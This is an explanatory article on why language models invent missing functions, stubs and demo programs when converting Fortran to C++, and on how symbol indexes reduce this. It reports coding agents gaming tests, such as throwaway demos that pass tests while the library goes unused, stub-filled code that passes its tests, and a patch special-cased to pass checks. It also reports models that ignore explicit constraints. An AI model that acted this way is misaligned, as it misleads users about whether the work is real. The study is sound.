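# Why language models invent missing code during code conversion, and how supplying context reduces it

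## What the model adds when a function is undefined

Code conversion means rewriting a program in another programming language so that it still computes the same results. Much scientific software is written in Fortran, and its owners often want it in C++, which has better support for graphics processors and a larger selection of modern libraries. Large language models can now do much of this rewriting. For a large program, a developer or an automated tool usually gives the model one source file or one function at a time, called the *target file*. The target file nearly always calls functions defined elsewhere, called *external functions*. The model has to convert these calls without seeing the functions' code, and sometimes it writes the missing functions itself.

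In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Code Translation and Software Development*, Dhruv and Dubey (2025) of Argonne National Laboratory describe converting a particle-physics program called MCFM from Fortran to C++. When they gave a model a subroutine that referred to external functions, without further guidance, the model often also invented code for those functions or added a main program to show the result running. They found this especially troublesome in large codebases whose files depend heavily on one another.

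MCFM is that kind of codebase. Campbell, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *MCFM-10.3 manual*, describe it as a parton-level Monte Carlo program, which uses random sampling to predict how the quarks and gluons inside colliding particles interact. It has roughly 450 to 500 source files of 50 to 70 lines each. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Harnessing LLMs for scientific computing*, the physicists wanted it in C++ so that it would work with other high-energy physics software. Dhruv and Dubey built CodeScribe to do the conversion. One of its commands maps the location of each function, and they created it because of the invented code. Dubey and Dhruv (2025), in *Adding New Capability in Existing Scientific Application with LLM Assistance*, have since extended the tool to write new code.

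The conversion averaged 2 to 3 files a day before CodeScribe and 10 to 12 a day with it, and by the time of the paper the whole program was in C++. At those rates, a codebase this size would take 150–250 working days without the tool and 38–50 with it. The rates come from one project, with no second team working without the tool for comparison. They also reflect everything CodeScribe does, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from suppressing invented functions.

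### Why one file is incomplete by design

Two programs turn C++ or Fortran source into an executable program. The first, the compiler, translates source files into machine code one at a time. It can compile a call to an external function without having that function's code. In C++ it needs only a *declaration*, which gives the function's name, arguments and return type. The *definition* is the full function, including its body. Programmers commonly collect declarations in a header, a file that other source files include. After reading the declaration, the compiler leaves a gap at the call, labelled with the function's name.

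The linker then searches the compiled files and libraries for the definition of each name and fills in its address. If it finds no definition, it stops with an "undefined reference" error. If two compiled files define the same ordinary function, it normally stops with a "multiple definition" error. These errors reflect C++'s one-definition rule, set out in the standard's working draft under *6 Basics [basic]*. Every function that a program uses must have a definition, and a second definition of an ordinary function makes the program invalid. In most cases, the draft doesn't require tools to report a violation.

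There is nothing wrong with a file that calls many functions it does not define. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) describes updating the chemistry program GAMESS from an old Fortran dialect to a newer one. Each unit of work is one file in a call graph of a million lines, and the other code that calls into that file has to stay unchanged.

Fortran makes it harder to tell whether a name refers to a function. In older Fortran, a programmer can declare an external function with a line that looks just like a variable declaration, and the linker finds the function later. The expression `name(i,j)` is also ambiguous, since it can be an array element, a function from another file, or a one-line "statement function" defined earlier in the code. In Dhruv and Dubey's tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo turned a statement function called `zab2` into a multidimensional array.

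### One routine and four bad conversions

Here is a made-up target file. It computes the force between two particles at distance `r`, weakened at short range by a damping factor.

```fortran
! force.f90
subroutine pair_force(r, q, f)
  implicit none
  double precision, intent(in)  :: r, q
  double precision, intent(out) :: f
  double precision :: damp
  f = q * damp(r) / r**2
end subroutine pair_force
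```

Nothing in the file says what `damp` does. Its definition is in `damp.f90`, which the model has not seen, and the formula there is 1 − exp(−(r/2.5)³). Suppose that someone has already converted that file to `damp.cpp`. A good conversion of the target file is then very short:

```cpp
// force.cpp
double damp(double r);        // declaration; the body is in damp.cpp

void pair_force(double r, double q, double& f) {
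    f = q * damp(r) / (r * r);
}
```

Anything beyond this is *unrequested code*. The most direct kind is an *invented definition*, a body for a function whose real body the model has never seen:

```cpp
double damp(double r) {
    return std::exp(-r);
}
```

The invented function makes the force about six times too strong at r = 1 and about 150 times too weak at r = 5, although it is a reasonable guess from the name. If the build includes `damp.cpp`, the linker finds two definitions and stops. This is the lucky outcome, but deleting the real copy would clear the error just as well as deleting the invented one.

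The linker may not report that the model's `damp` duplicates the real one, in which case the program builds and prints wrong numbers. This can happen in several ways. The model may mark its function `static`, which hides it from other files, so `pair_force` uses the guess while the rest of the program uses the real function. The real `damp` may be in a static library, from which a linker normally takes only the pieces the program still needs. Since the program already has a `damp`, the linker may never load the real one. Or the real `damp` may still be in Fortran. Fortran compilers usually give a function a slightly different name in the machine code, commonly with an underscore at the end, so the linker treats the two versions as unrelated functions.

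A *stub* is a placeholder body that lets the code compile or run without doing the real work:

```cpp
double damp(double r) {
    return 1.0;   // TODO: implement damping
}
```

This can cause the same duplicate-definition error. When it doesn't, it can be harder to catch than the wild guess, because a damping factor of 1 gives the ordinary undamped force. At r = 5 the error is about 0.03%, small enough to pass a loose test, but at r = 0.1 the force is more than 15,000 times too strong.

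Stubs also appear when the model has the source code it was supposed to convert. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) studied conversion from C to Rust by coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The *ORBIT* system starts each Rust function as an `unimplemented!()` marker, which halts the program if execution reaches it. Some agents running open-source models replaced the marker with TODO comments. In a separate test, an agent working without the system produced code that built and passed its tests but covered only 64.4% of the functions and 3.0% of the test cases. Missing context does not explain these cases, since the agents could open the C files. For `damp` too, a clean build is weak evidence that a function body is real.

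The third kind is redeclaration. The target file does need a declaration of `damp`, so the fault lies in writing one that contradicts the real function. The simplest way is to carry the Fortran line across unchanged:

```cpp
void pair_force(double r, double q, double& f) {
    double damp;                   // now a variable
    f = q * damp(r) / (r * r);     // a variable cannot take an argument
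}
```

The compiler rejects this. A subtler mistake is to declare `float damp(double r);`, with the wrong return type. GCC and Clang on Linux encode an ordinary function's argument types in the name the linker uses, but not its return type, so the link succeeds and `pair_force` reads an eight-byte number as if it were a four-byte one.

Redeclared types are worse, because an ordinary linker does not compare them. Suppose `pair_force` took a particle record instead of plain numbers, and the model hadn't seen the record and wrote its own version with the fields in a different order. Both files would compile, but the code in each would misread data from the other. CERT's *DCL60-CPP. Obey the one-definition rule*, a page from a secure-coding standard, describes a related case. Two files share a structure holding one character and one integer. The first file packs the fields tightly and the second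 leaves padding between them, so on a typical machine the structure takes five bytes in the first and eight in the second. A function in the second file can then write past the end of an object that the first file created.

Dhruv and Dubey report that, during conversion, models frequently introduced wrong data types or redefined existing structures when they had no draft to work from. *RustAssure* (2025), another C-to-Rust system, translates each structure once in advance and gives the model that version with every function that uses it, so that the definition stays the same across functions.

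Last comes the *demonstration main program*:

```cpp
int main() {
    double f;
    pair_force(1.0, 1.0, f);
    std::cout << "Force: " << f << "\n";
}
```

An ordinary C++ program starts from a single `main` function. The full application already has one, so linking this file into it normally fails because `main` is defined twice. The demonstration also needs some body for `damp` before it can run by itself, so it naturally comes with an invented definition or a stub. With the invented `exp(-r)`, it prints `Force: 0.367879`, which looks like success, but the correct value is 0.061995.

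*Building to the Test* (2026) documents a more elaborate version of this. It asked coding agents to write a library and gave some of them access to the tests while they worked. Those agents passed the tests by putting the tested behaviour straight into a throwaway demo, and left the library unused or missing. Their demo was meant to pass tests rather than show off a conversion, but in both cases the model wrote running code in place of the code somebody wanted.

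### Whether newer models still do it

Dhruv and Dubey's published comparison covered CodeLlama, Mistral, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, all now old. Reports from 2026 show that much stronger models still add things nobody requested, though not always missing functions.

Marinov and Sfiligoi (2026), in *Structuring agentic AI for HPC code modernization*, converted a solid-mechanics program of about 60,000 lines from Fortran to C++, mostly with GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. They found that the most complex models were more likely to ignore explicit constraints and make unrequested refactors. They also found what they call "ghost bugs", translations that looked complete and compiled but failed the mathematical checks. They attribute these bugs to overload, because the routines concerned could modify about 500 global variables, more than the model could keep track of. An unseen `damp` is a different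 cause, but it also leads to plausible code that produces wrong numbers.

A Fortran developer's blog, Degenerate Conic, has a smaller example in the other direction. In *Brouwer-Lyddane Elements* (2026), the developer describes having an AI convert orbital code from a NASA C++ program. The original reported errors through the larger application's messaging system. The AI removed that dependency by making every routine return an integer error code, an interface change nobody had asked for. In an earlier post about a conversion with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the developer complained that the model kept writing code from first principles instead of translating faithfully, and that it produced far too many tests. The August conversion of the orbital code went much more smoothly, but the developer could not tell whether the AI had improved or the algorithm was easier.

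None of these reports measures how often a 2026 model invents an external function when given only one file. The direct observation is still Argonne's.

### The reverse error

A model can also call a function that doesn't exist. For example, the converted `pair_force` might call `physics::damping_factor(r)`, a plausible but made-up name. This often happens with libraries, where the model has to find a counterpart in the new language. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (2026) treats made-up library functions as one of the main obstacles to converting such projects.

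A translation can also be partly correct, with a faithful call to a function that has not been converted. *A Pilot Study on LLM-Based Agentic Translation from Android to iOS* (2025) found a translated method that called `FetchThreadData` and `MockHandler`, two pieces of project code with no implementation in the output.

All of these look alike if only the file is visible. The correct version of `force.cpp` also calls a function that it does not define. Only the rest of the codebase can show that `damp` is real and `damping_factor` is not, so a rule such as "the output must contain no undefined functions" would favor the invented code over the correct version.

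Build errors also need careful interpretation, because the model doesn't cause all of them. *ParEval-Repo* (2025), a benchmark in which models translate whole scientific repositories, found that undeclared names and mismatched function arguments or types were common across most of its models and applications, which suggests that models have trouble keeping files consistent with each other. But *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026), which manually inspected 150 failed translations, describes linker errors that occurred because the test script left out the flag for a required library, such as `-lm` for mathematical functions.

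Practitioners noticed the invented functions early, and some suggested a remedy. In *Trying to convert fortran to c++ not converting all code*, an undated thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that ChatGPT replaces long stretches of Fortran with outlines. One reply recommends supplying a single function at a time, along with the interfaces of related functions ("think C header"), so that the model does not create them. For `pair_force`, that would mean adding the line `double damp(double r);` to the prompt. Another post reports that telling the model to treat all function calls as `extern`, the C++ keyword for something defined elsewhere, didn't help. The header line gives the model the function's actual name and types, whereas the `extern` instruction tells the model only that a definition exists. Two forum posts are too little evidence to show that this difference is why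 one approach worked and the other failed.

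## Why models fill the gap

There are four main explanations for why a model writes its own `damp`. It may be continuing the pattern of the source files it learned from. It may have no way of knowing that the rest of the program exists. Its training may have taught it to guess when information is missing. Or the user may want code that builds and runs, and a made-up body does that as well as the real one. All four can be true at once, and the evidence does not cleanly separate them, but they predict different results once the model learns where the real `damp` is.

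### Source files rarely stop after one function

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text that includes many whole source files. In those files, a function usually appears alongside other code, such as helper functions, tests and perhaps a main program. So at the end of `pair_force`, a model that has learned this pattern well may give another function a higher probability than the end of the file.

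In *When to Stop?*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much unnecessary output models of the time produced when writing code. They gave five open models 100 short programming problems in each of Python, JavaScript, Go and C++, and collected 2,000 outputs. Each prompt looked like an unfinished file, with the first line of a function and a comment describing what it should do. Three programmers then cut each output down to the code the function needed. Depending on the model and language, 59–100% of the outputs contained unnecessary text, such as extra functions, test code, or comments that repeated until the output hit its 300-token limit. CodeLlama-34B's C++ answers averaged 180 tokens when 73 would have been enough.

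One of the five models, Phind-CodeLlama, was CodeLlama-34B fine-tuned (trained further) on about 80,000 programming problems and solutions. Excess code appeared in 59% of its Python outputs and 81% of its JavaScript outputs, compared with 97% and 98% for the original CodeLlama-34B. In C++ the drop was smaller, from 100% to 90%, and in Go there was none. Guo and colleagues believe the excess comes mainly from pretraining on files full of functions, tests and comments, but they did not test this by training a model on different files.

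One remedy was a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at each token to predict whether it should stop. If most predictions on a line favor stopping, the output ends there. This made the models 1.34 to 4.52 times as fast, with almost no change in how many problems they solved.

It would not have caught an invented `damp`, though. The programmers who trimmed the outputs had to leave the code working, and the automatic labels that trained the classifier treated every function the target function called as wanted code. By either standard, a made-up body for `damp` is part of the answer. The study is therefore good evidence about stray tests and extra functions in older models, but it gives little information about invented definitions.

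There seems to be no comparable count for current models. The nearest evidence comes from *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, in which Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inspected 812 bug repairs by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They found only one case of an unnecessary new function that conflicted with the existing code. But a request to repair particular functions leaves less room for additions than a request to convert a file. The Fortran developer who used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 for conversion still complained of far too many tests, so the tendency has probably weakened but not disappeared.

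### The prompt leaves out where the code belongs

The Fortran in the prompt is the same whether `pair_force` is all the code the user has or one file of a large program. Writing a `damp` is reasonable in the first case, because the C++ version cannot run without one, but it is a mistake in the second.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, shows how much a single line of context could matter. The numbers below are made up to show how a sensible reader would weigh the clues, and are not measurements of any language model.

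Suppose that 90% of short conversion requests are self-contained, meaning that the person has no other code and wants something that runs, and that the other 10% come from larger projects. A call to an undefined function should be more common in project files. Suppose that it appears in 10% of the self-contained requests and 60% of the project requests. Then 9% of all short requests are self-contained and include such a call (0.90 × 0.10), while 6% come from projects and include one (0.10 × 0.60). A request with such a call is therefore still more likely to be self-contained, by odds of 3 to 2, and a model that acted on those odds would write a body for the missing function.

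Suppose the prompt also says "`damp` is defined in `damp.f90`", and that 30% of people with a project would include a line like this, but only 1% of people without a project would. The products become 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009 for people without a project and 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.018 for people with one, so the odds that the user has no project are 1 to 20.

| | Self-contained | Part of a project |
|---|---|---|
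| Before reading the code | 90% | 10% |
| After seeing the undefined call | 60% | 40% |
| After reading "defined in `damp.f90`" | about 5% | about 95% |

The line has this effect because it is 30 times as common in project requests as in self-contained ones. A vaguer line that was only five times as common would leave a 23% chance that the request was self-contained. If this account is right, specific context should work better than a general hint.

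The line gives the model a reason not to write the body, but the model still needs the declaration to write the call correctly.

### A guess scores better than an admission

Researchers call a plausible but false or unsupported output a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training produces hallucinations and ordinary testing perpetuates them.

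To write only valid statements, a model must in effect tell them from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly, a model fresh from pretraining has an error rate when writing that is at least twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones. A model can't reliably do this sorting for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

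They do not discuss private functions, but the formula inside `damp` is a similar kind of fact. The cube and the 2.5 can't be inferred from the name, and if the code is private, the formula may never have appeared in the training data. A model could still avoid the error by answering "I don't know", so the missing information alone doesn't explain why it guesses.

After pretraining, developers tune their models and compare them on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for everything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for that answer. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a model tries to fix a real software problem and its patch either passes the tests or fails.

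"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks state a penalty for wrong answers. With a confidence threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero. Suppose that a guess at `damp` has a 5% chance of being right. Under the usual scoring, which has no penalty for wrong answers, the guess earns an average of 0.05 points, more than "I don't know" would. Under the proposed scoring, it loses an average of 8.5 points.

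The argument fits code conversion imperfectly. Someone who doesn't know a birthday can only guess or abstain, but a model that doesn't know `damp` can declare it and call it without knowing its body. That would pass a test that links in the rest of the program, but it would fail a test that runs the converted file alone, because the linker would find no definition. So the strength of the incentive to invent a body depends on which kind of test was used in training.

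The benchmark *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) shows how readily models guess about software they cannot know. It tested 17 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, on 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy because they involved a package that does not exist, an impossible algorithm or contradictory requirements. In 54% of their responses, the models wrote code that depended on something nonexistent or impossible. They refused in 31%. The benchmark also included 91 similar requests that were possible, and the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to them.

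One request was for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a nonexistent JavaScript package for loading settings from a file. Of the 17 models, 16 answered as if it existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip.

Larger models were much better at spotting impossible algorithms and contradictions, with the rate of bad answers on those requests falling from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest. For plausible names that did not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. Models caught misspelled package names 86% of the time, but they treated invented, correctly spelled JavaScript package names as real 94% of the time. They also accepted 76% of requests to use a nonexistent C header. The study covered no closed models, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current systems.

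Unlike the fictional package, `damp` exists. But a model has no real knowledge of either name, and *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of nonexistent concepts, found that models treat invented concepts much as they treat rare real ones. A more serious difference is that most of the models' code *called* the fictional package instead of trying to implement it. A model that called `damp` in the same way would write a correct file, provided it guessed the argument types correctly. However, in 18% of the bad answers about plausible names, the code would run and only the claims about it were false. In those answers, the model had typically written ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it, which is very close to inventing a definition.

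Two other results suggest that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. In 19% of all bad answers, the response warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, but included the code anyway. The wording of the request also seemed to matter. Requests that began with "We're modernizing a service and need to" got bad answers 63% of the time, compared with 43% for those that began with "I'm learning [language] and want to". Code conversion prompts are much more like the first wording. However, each request appeared with only one wording, so some of the difference could come from the requests themselves.

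### A compiler accepts almost any body

`force.cpp` can compile with only a declaration of `damp`, but the program needs a body for `damp` to run, and it builds whether that body returns `exp(-r)`, `1.0` or the real formula. If the instructions require the converted file to run by itself, a model without access to `damp.f90` can comply only by inventing the body.

How often this pressure causes errors depends on how often models lack the project information they need. Several groups have sorted faulty generated code by type or cause, and their results give a rough estimate of how often this information is missing.

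*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, all now old, on 230 Python functions from real projects. The models were given each function's description and first line, but not the surrounding code. The researchers classified 24.56% of the hallucinations as conflicts with the project. Nearly half of these, 11.26% of the total, involved dependencies that were undefined or not imported. In one case the project contained `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`, but the model called `generate_default_schema()`, which did not exist. The researchers also note that in earlier benchmarks models tended to write standalone code instead of using the project's existing functions. This tendency would lead them to invent definitions.

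*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,120 outputs from five models and attributed a similar share of the hallucinating samples, 26.24%, at least partly to missing domain or project knowledge. It observed that models "end up making guesses" when a prompt left out necessary project code. It attributed 80.86% to limitations of the models themselves, and the figures overlap because one sample can have several causes. The larger figure is hard to interpret because the labellers chose that category whenever they saw no obvious flaw in the prompt. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 60 papers, likewise concludes that hallucination is more likely with private codebases, because models have seen too little of them in training.

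Cai and colleagues tested newer models on Java bugs. They gave each model the faulty functions and usually some of the project's tests, but not the complete source files. Of the 812 repairs they inspected, 590 contained a hallucination. Among these, 91 (15%) fell into three of their categories that point to missing project context: names that do not exist, missing imports, and misused library or project functions. In one case, the developers' repair used a variable called `removeGlobals`, which was not in the code the model was given. The model wrote `removeGlobal`, and the patch did not compile.

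The share was higher when the models wrote new tests, which have to fit into an existing test file. Of the 185 faulty tests, 52 (28%) fell into categories that Cai and colleagues link to missing context. Ten of them repeated a declaration that the file already contained, much as an invented `damp` duplicates the real one. Cai and colleagues describe missing context only as a potential contributor to these errors. Most of the faulty repairs had other problems. In 46% of them, the model changed code that was not causing the bug.

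The repairs also show how code can pass a check without working correctly. About 16% of the faulty patches passed all of the project developers' tests. To fix a bug in how a charting library copied data series, Claude added a special case for empty series. This avoided the failure that the tests checked for but left the copying method wrong. An invented `damp` passes the compiler's check in the same way, and that check is much weaker than the tests.

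### What context should fix, and what it may not

If the main problem is an ambiguous prompt, then accurate context should prevent most invented definitions. Models that reason better should still need that context, because they cannot work out the contents of a file they have not seen. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoner among their five models, hallucinated the least overall, but errors about libraries and the project made up a larger share of its hallucinations than of any other model's.

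Direct tests of added context have been small, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues took seven outputs from a small model that had library or project hallucinations and added relevant code from the repository to the prompts. Only two of the new outputs still had the problem. Zhang and colleagues added ten snippets from the repository to each prompt, and ChatGPT's success rate rose only from 10.40% to 12.61%. They chose snippets that shared words with the task description, which may have left out the function the model needed. The small gain could therefore mean either that context helps little or that these snippets were the wrong context.

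If models invent missing code to meet build demands, a declaration of `damp` should remove the need to invent a body when `force.cpp` only has to compile. If the file also has to run alone, it still needs a body for `damp`, no matter how well the prompt describes the real one. The solution is then to link the real `damp` or to stop asking for a file that runs alone.

If training rewards guessing, context should help only with the code it covers. A model given the location of `damp` doesn't need to guess it, but may still guess about the next function the prompt leaves out. Incorrect context is also a risk, because a model that treats `dotenv-vault-lite` as real may also follow a prompt that names the wrong file.

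Supplying context should have the least effect on habits learned from training files. A model that knows where `damp` is located still has no reason to leave out tests or a demonstration main program, so preventing those requires separate instructions or a filter on the output. Some failures occur even when the model already has the information. The agents that left TODO comments in their Rust code could open the original C files, and other agents rewrite functions they have already read. In *Are They All Good?* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied three reasoning models and traced 53.6% of the flaws in their written reasoning to unclear requirements or missing context. But even when the reasoning was correct, 18.5% of the resulting code contained errors, mostly because the model did not follow its own plan.

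A fair test would be to convert the same files with and without the line about `damp.f90`, counting invented definitions and demonstration main programs separately. If the invented definitions come mainly from ambiguity and the main programs mainly from habit, including the line should sharply reduce the invented definitions but leave most of the main programs in place.

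## Mapping the codebase before prompting

Someone has to find out that `damp` is in `damp.f90` before putting that in a prompt. Doing this for a whole program takes a list of the names that each target file uses but does not define, and a *symbol index*, which lists the file that defines each name. Ordinary software can build both more safely than a language model, which might invent an entry.

### From an undefined name to a file

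The first list for `force.f90` takes a minute to make by hand. The file defines `pair_force`, and `r`, `q` and `f` are its arguments, which leaves only `damp`. The code writes `damp(r)`, which must be a call to a function defined elsewhere. `damp` is declared with a type but no dimensions, so it is not an array. No earlier line such as `damp(x) = ...` defines it as a statement function, and Fortran has no built-in function of that name.

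CodeScribe's Index command finds out where. A developer runs `code-scribe index` on the project's top directory, and the command writes a file called `scribe.yaml` in each directory below it. YAML is a plain-text format for nested lists. For every source file in the directory, the YAML file lists the functions, the subroutines (which return results through their arguments) and the modules (named collections of code and data that other files can import). In the layout that CodeScribe's README gives, the entry for the running example would be:

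```yaml
directory: src
files:
  damp.f90:
    modules: []
    subroutines: []
    functions:
      - damp
  force.f90:
    modules: []
    subroutines:
      - pair_force
    functions: []
```

This goes from file to function, but the question about `damp` goes the other way. So when another command needs the index, CodeScribe loads all the YAML files and turns them into one inverse dictionary, which in this case would contain:

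```
damp        ->  src/damp.f90
pair_force  ->  src/force.f90
```

Before the model sees the target file, CodeScribe's Draft command makes a rough C++ version of it. The command uses this dictionary to look up the external names it recognizes and adds comments about them. For `pair_force`, a comment might read "`damp` is an external function defined in `src/damp.f90`".

Dhruv and Dubey compared drafts with and without these comments on an MCFM file that calls four external functions, `lnrat`, `L0`, `L1` and `Lsm1`. With the comments, the model treated all four as functions defined elsewhere. Without them, it copied their Fortran declarations into C++, where they became variables and broke the build. This is a single example, and Dhruv and Dubey add that the model still hallucinated occasionally when the draft identified the external functions.

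The index also gives only the location of `damp`, not its argument or return type, so a tool must open `damp.f90` to write `double damp(double r);`. It has no entries for named constants or data types, which a target file can also use from other files. In MCFM, one small file defines constants such as `dp`, which stands for double precision, and more than 200 other files use them. An index of modules, subroutines and functions would list that file's module but not `dp`.

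### Why Fortran hides external names

*FORTRAN 77* is the 1977 version of the language, and much old scientific code still follows it. Eli's *FORTRAN 77 Semantic Analysis*, a formal specification, sorts the names in a program into 11 classes. Names from five of these classes can appear in an expression as `w(i)`. Here `w` may be an array, an external function, a statement function, a built-in function, or a function that the caller passed in as an argument, and you can tell which only from the declarations.

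The same ambiguity affects compilers. According to LLVM's documentation for its Fortran compiler, Flang, the compiler first parses `a(b)` as a function call and changes it to an array element later, once it has determined what `a` is. Statement functions cause a similar problem. The line `w(i) = 2.0` stores a number if `w` is an array, but otherwise it can define a function. LLVM's bug report *An array store operation is incorrectly recognized as a statement function* (2022) describes Flang misidentifying such lines, which caused programs to lose updates to their arrays. A quick indexing script is unlikely to do better unless it also reads the declarations.

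The declarations may not be in the file at all. Suppose that the programmer had put `damp` in a module called `damping`:

```fortran
subroutine pair_force(r, q, f)
  use damping
  implicit none
  double precision, intent(in)  :: r, q
  double precision, intent(out) :: f
  f = q * damp(r) / r**2
end subroutine pair_force
```

The `use` line imports every public name in the module without listing any of them. `damp` now appears only where the code calls it. A reader can still tell that it is a function, because `r` is not an integer and so cannot be an array index, but `damp(i)` with an integer `i` could be a function call or an array element. The definition may not be in `damping` either, since that module may import `damp` from a second module and pass it on. A `use` line can also rename what it imports, so the function called `damp` here may have a different name in its definition.

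Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine (2026) say in *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* that converting tightly connected code one file at a time fails because the language model invents data types it could find only by following a chain of several `use` lines. Their own program, a 19,000-line model of plant canopies, has 315 `use` links among 76 modules, or about four imports per module, and one module has 40. Programmers can avoid much of this searching by writing `use damping, only: damp`, which names what the file imports, but old code often leaves out the `only` list.

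### Ways to build the index

The simplest method is pattern matching. A script searches each line for text such as `function` followed by a name. It takes little time to write, and it works on code that no longer compiles. Dubey and Dhruv describe CodeScribe as using pattern recognition to spot external modules and subroutines. But a line that looks like a definition may not be one. Fortran programmers can describe a function from another file in an interface block:

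```fortran
interface
  double precision function damp(r)
    double precision, intent(in) :: r
  end function damp
end interface
```

If a file only declares `damp`, a script that searches for `function damp` would wrongly record that file as the one that defines it, and the prompt would pass the mistake to the model. The script can also mishandle definitions split across lines and the `entry` statement, which gives one function a second name.

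A syntax-tree parser avoids many of these errors. It breaks the code into nested parts, so an indexer can detect that a function heading is inside an interface block. Tree-sitter is a widely used parser of this kind, with grammars for many languages. It can also parse past text it doesn't understand, which helps with broken or unusual files. Linck, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX*, chose it over line-based pattern matching for a conversion system called LAFT. For each function or subroutine, LAFT records the arguments' types, their array dimensions, and whether they are inputs or outputs, along with the procedure's module and that module's imports. Unlike CodeScribe's YAML files, these records contain enough information to write a declaration.

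LAFT still needs pattern matching for a few details that the Fortran grammar does not expose, such as some array bounds. Its module graph includes only `use` links within the code being translated, so library modules are missing. Linck and colleagues tested the system on one compact rain simulation, and a program like MCFM would be a harder test of the indexing. Any syntax tree shows only how the code is written, so a separate step has to work out which `damp` a call refers to.

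A language server, the program behind the "go to definition" command in a code editor, can also find where each name in the code is defined. For C and C++, a common choice is clangd, which uses the Clang compiler's own analysis and so handles includes, macros and functions that share a name. A model can also query it during the conversion. Clangd needs the project's compiler settings, usually from a file called `compile_commands.json`, and its results get worse if the settings are wrong or a header is missing. It does not read Fortran, so in a Fortran-to-C++ project it can index only the converted C++ code, and a Fortran server such as fortls has to index the rest.

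Even compiler-grade analysis involves choices about what to record. In *Enabling Memory Safety of C Programs using LLMs*, Mohammed, Lal and colleagues (2024) used Clang to build a dependency graph of C programs, which links each piece of code to everything it uses. The graph records only direct calls. When a program calls a function through a pointer, which can refer to different functions at different times, the graph links to the pointer's type, not to the functions it might call. It also omits anything that a macro depends on, though they found no need to include these dependencies for programs of up to 20,000 lines. Fortran also has indirect calls. If `pair_force` received `damp` as an argument, the index could not show which function `damp` was, and the converted code should also accept the function from its caller.

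Dedicated Fortran analysers produce dependency graphs directly. Lahlou, Kudapa and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Translation Pipeline of CLM-ml to JAX*, built one that reads code from FORTRAN 77 to Fortran 2008. It outputs the links between modules and the calls between procedures in machine-readable formats, and it detects circular dependencies between modules. The same graphs can be used to set the order of conversion. However, parsers made for one language can be strict. For example, fparser, a Fortran parser written in Python, stops with a syntax error on invalid code, and by default it may not accept every extension that an old program relies on.

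The developers of CodeScribe have more recently used Doxygen, a documentation generator that can also map calls. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used its map to help coding agents choose MCFM files to convert. The map gave the number of unconverted files that depended on each file. For the file that defines `dp`, that number was 8, although more than 200 files use it. Doxygen had counted `dp` when it appeared as an argument, as in `real(nf,dp)`, but not in declarations such as `real(dp) :: nf`, where it nearly always appears. This kind of error is hard to notice because the map still shows some dependencies. The README of FORD, a documentation generator made for Fortran, gives Doxygen's "poor handling of Fortran" as the reason for writing it.

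If the original program builds, its object files are a good check on all of these methods, because they contain the references that the compiler left for the linker to resolve. On Linux, `nm -u force.o` lists those references, and for `pair_force` it would print `damp_`, with the usual Fortran underscore. If `damp` came from a module named `damping`, the GNU compiler would label it `__damping_MOD_damp`, which identifies the module even if the file imported `damp` through other modules. The list covers functions and shared data but not types or constants like `dp`, and it reflects only the build options used.

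### What the index can miss

Some source files do not exist until the build starts. A build script may generate a header with the machine's settings, or produce several versions of a function from one template. An index made from a fresh copy of the repository would have no entries for them, so `damp` could look missing even though the build would create it. This can be fixed by running the configuration and generation steps first, then indexing their output along with the source.

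Many Fortran projects run a preprocessor, which changes the text of the code before compilation. A file might contain a fast `damp` for one machine and a portable `damp` for all others, with an `#ifdef` line to choose between them. A tool that ignores the preprocessor finds both definitions, while one that runs it finds only the definition for the machine whose settings it used. Macros can also assemble a function's name from pieces, so a text search for the full name finds nothing.

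Two functions can also share a name. A project may keep an old `damp_backup.f90` that nobody compiles, or have a private function called `init` in each of ten modules. If the inverse dictionary stores only one file per name, each new match overwrites the previous one without warning. It should store every match with its module, so that the target file's `use` lines can identify the right one. If the match is still ambiguous, the build files show which source files go into the program. The index also has to treat `Damp` and `DAMP` as the same name, since Fortran, unlike C++, ignores case.

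Finally, the indexing tool may fail to read a file, and everything defined there will seem to be missing. Dhruv and colleagues handle this with a score called `blind`, which records whether the parser could analyse each file. A failed search for `damp` then comes with a list of the files the parser could not analyse.

### Sorting the undefined names

Each name on the first list should end up in one of four groups, and the group determines what the model should do with it.

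| Where the definition is | How to tell | What to do |
|---|---|---|
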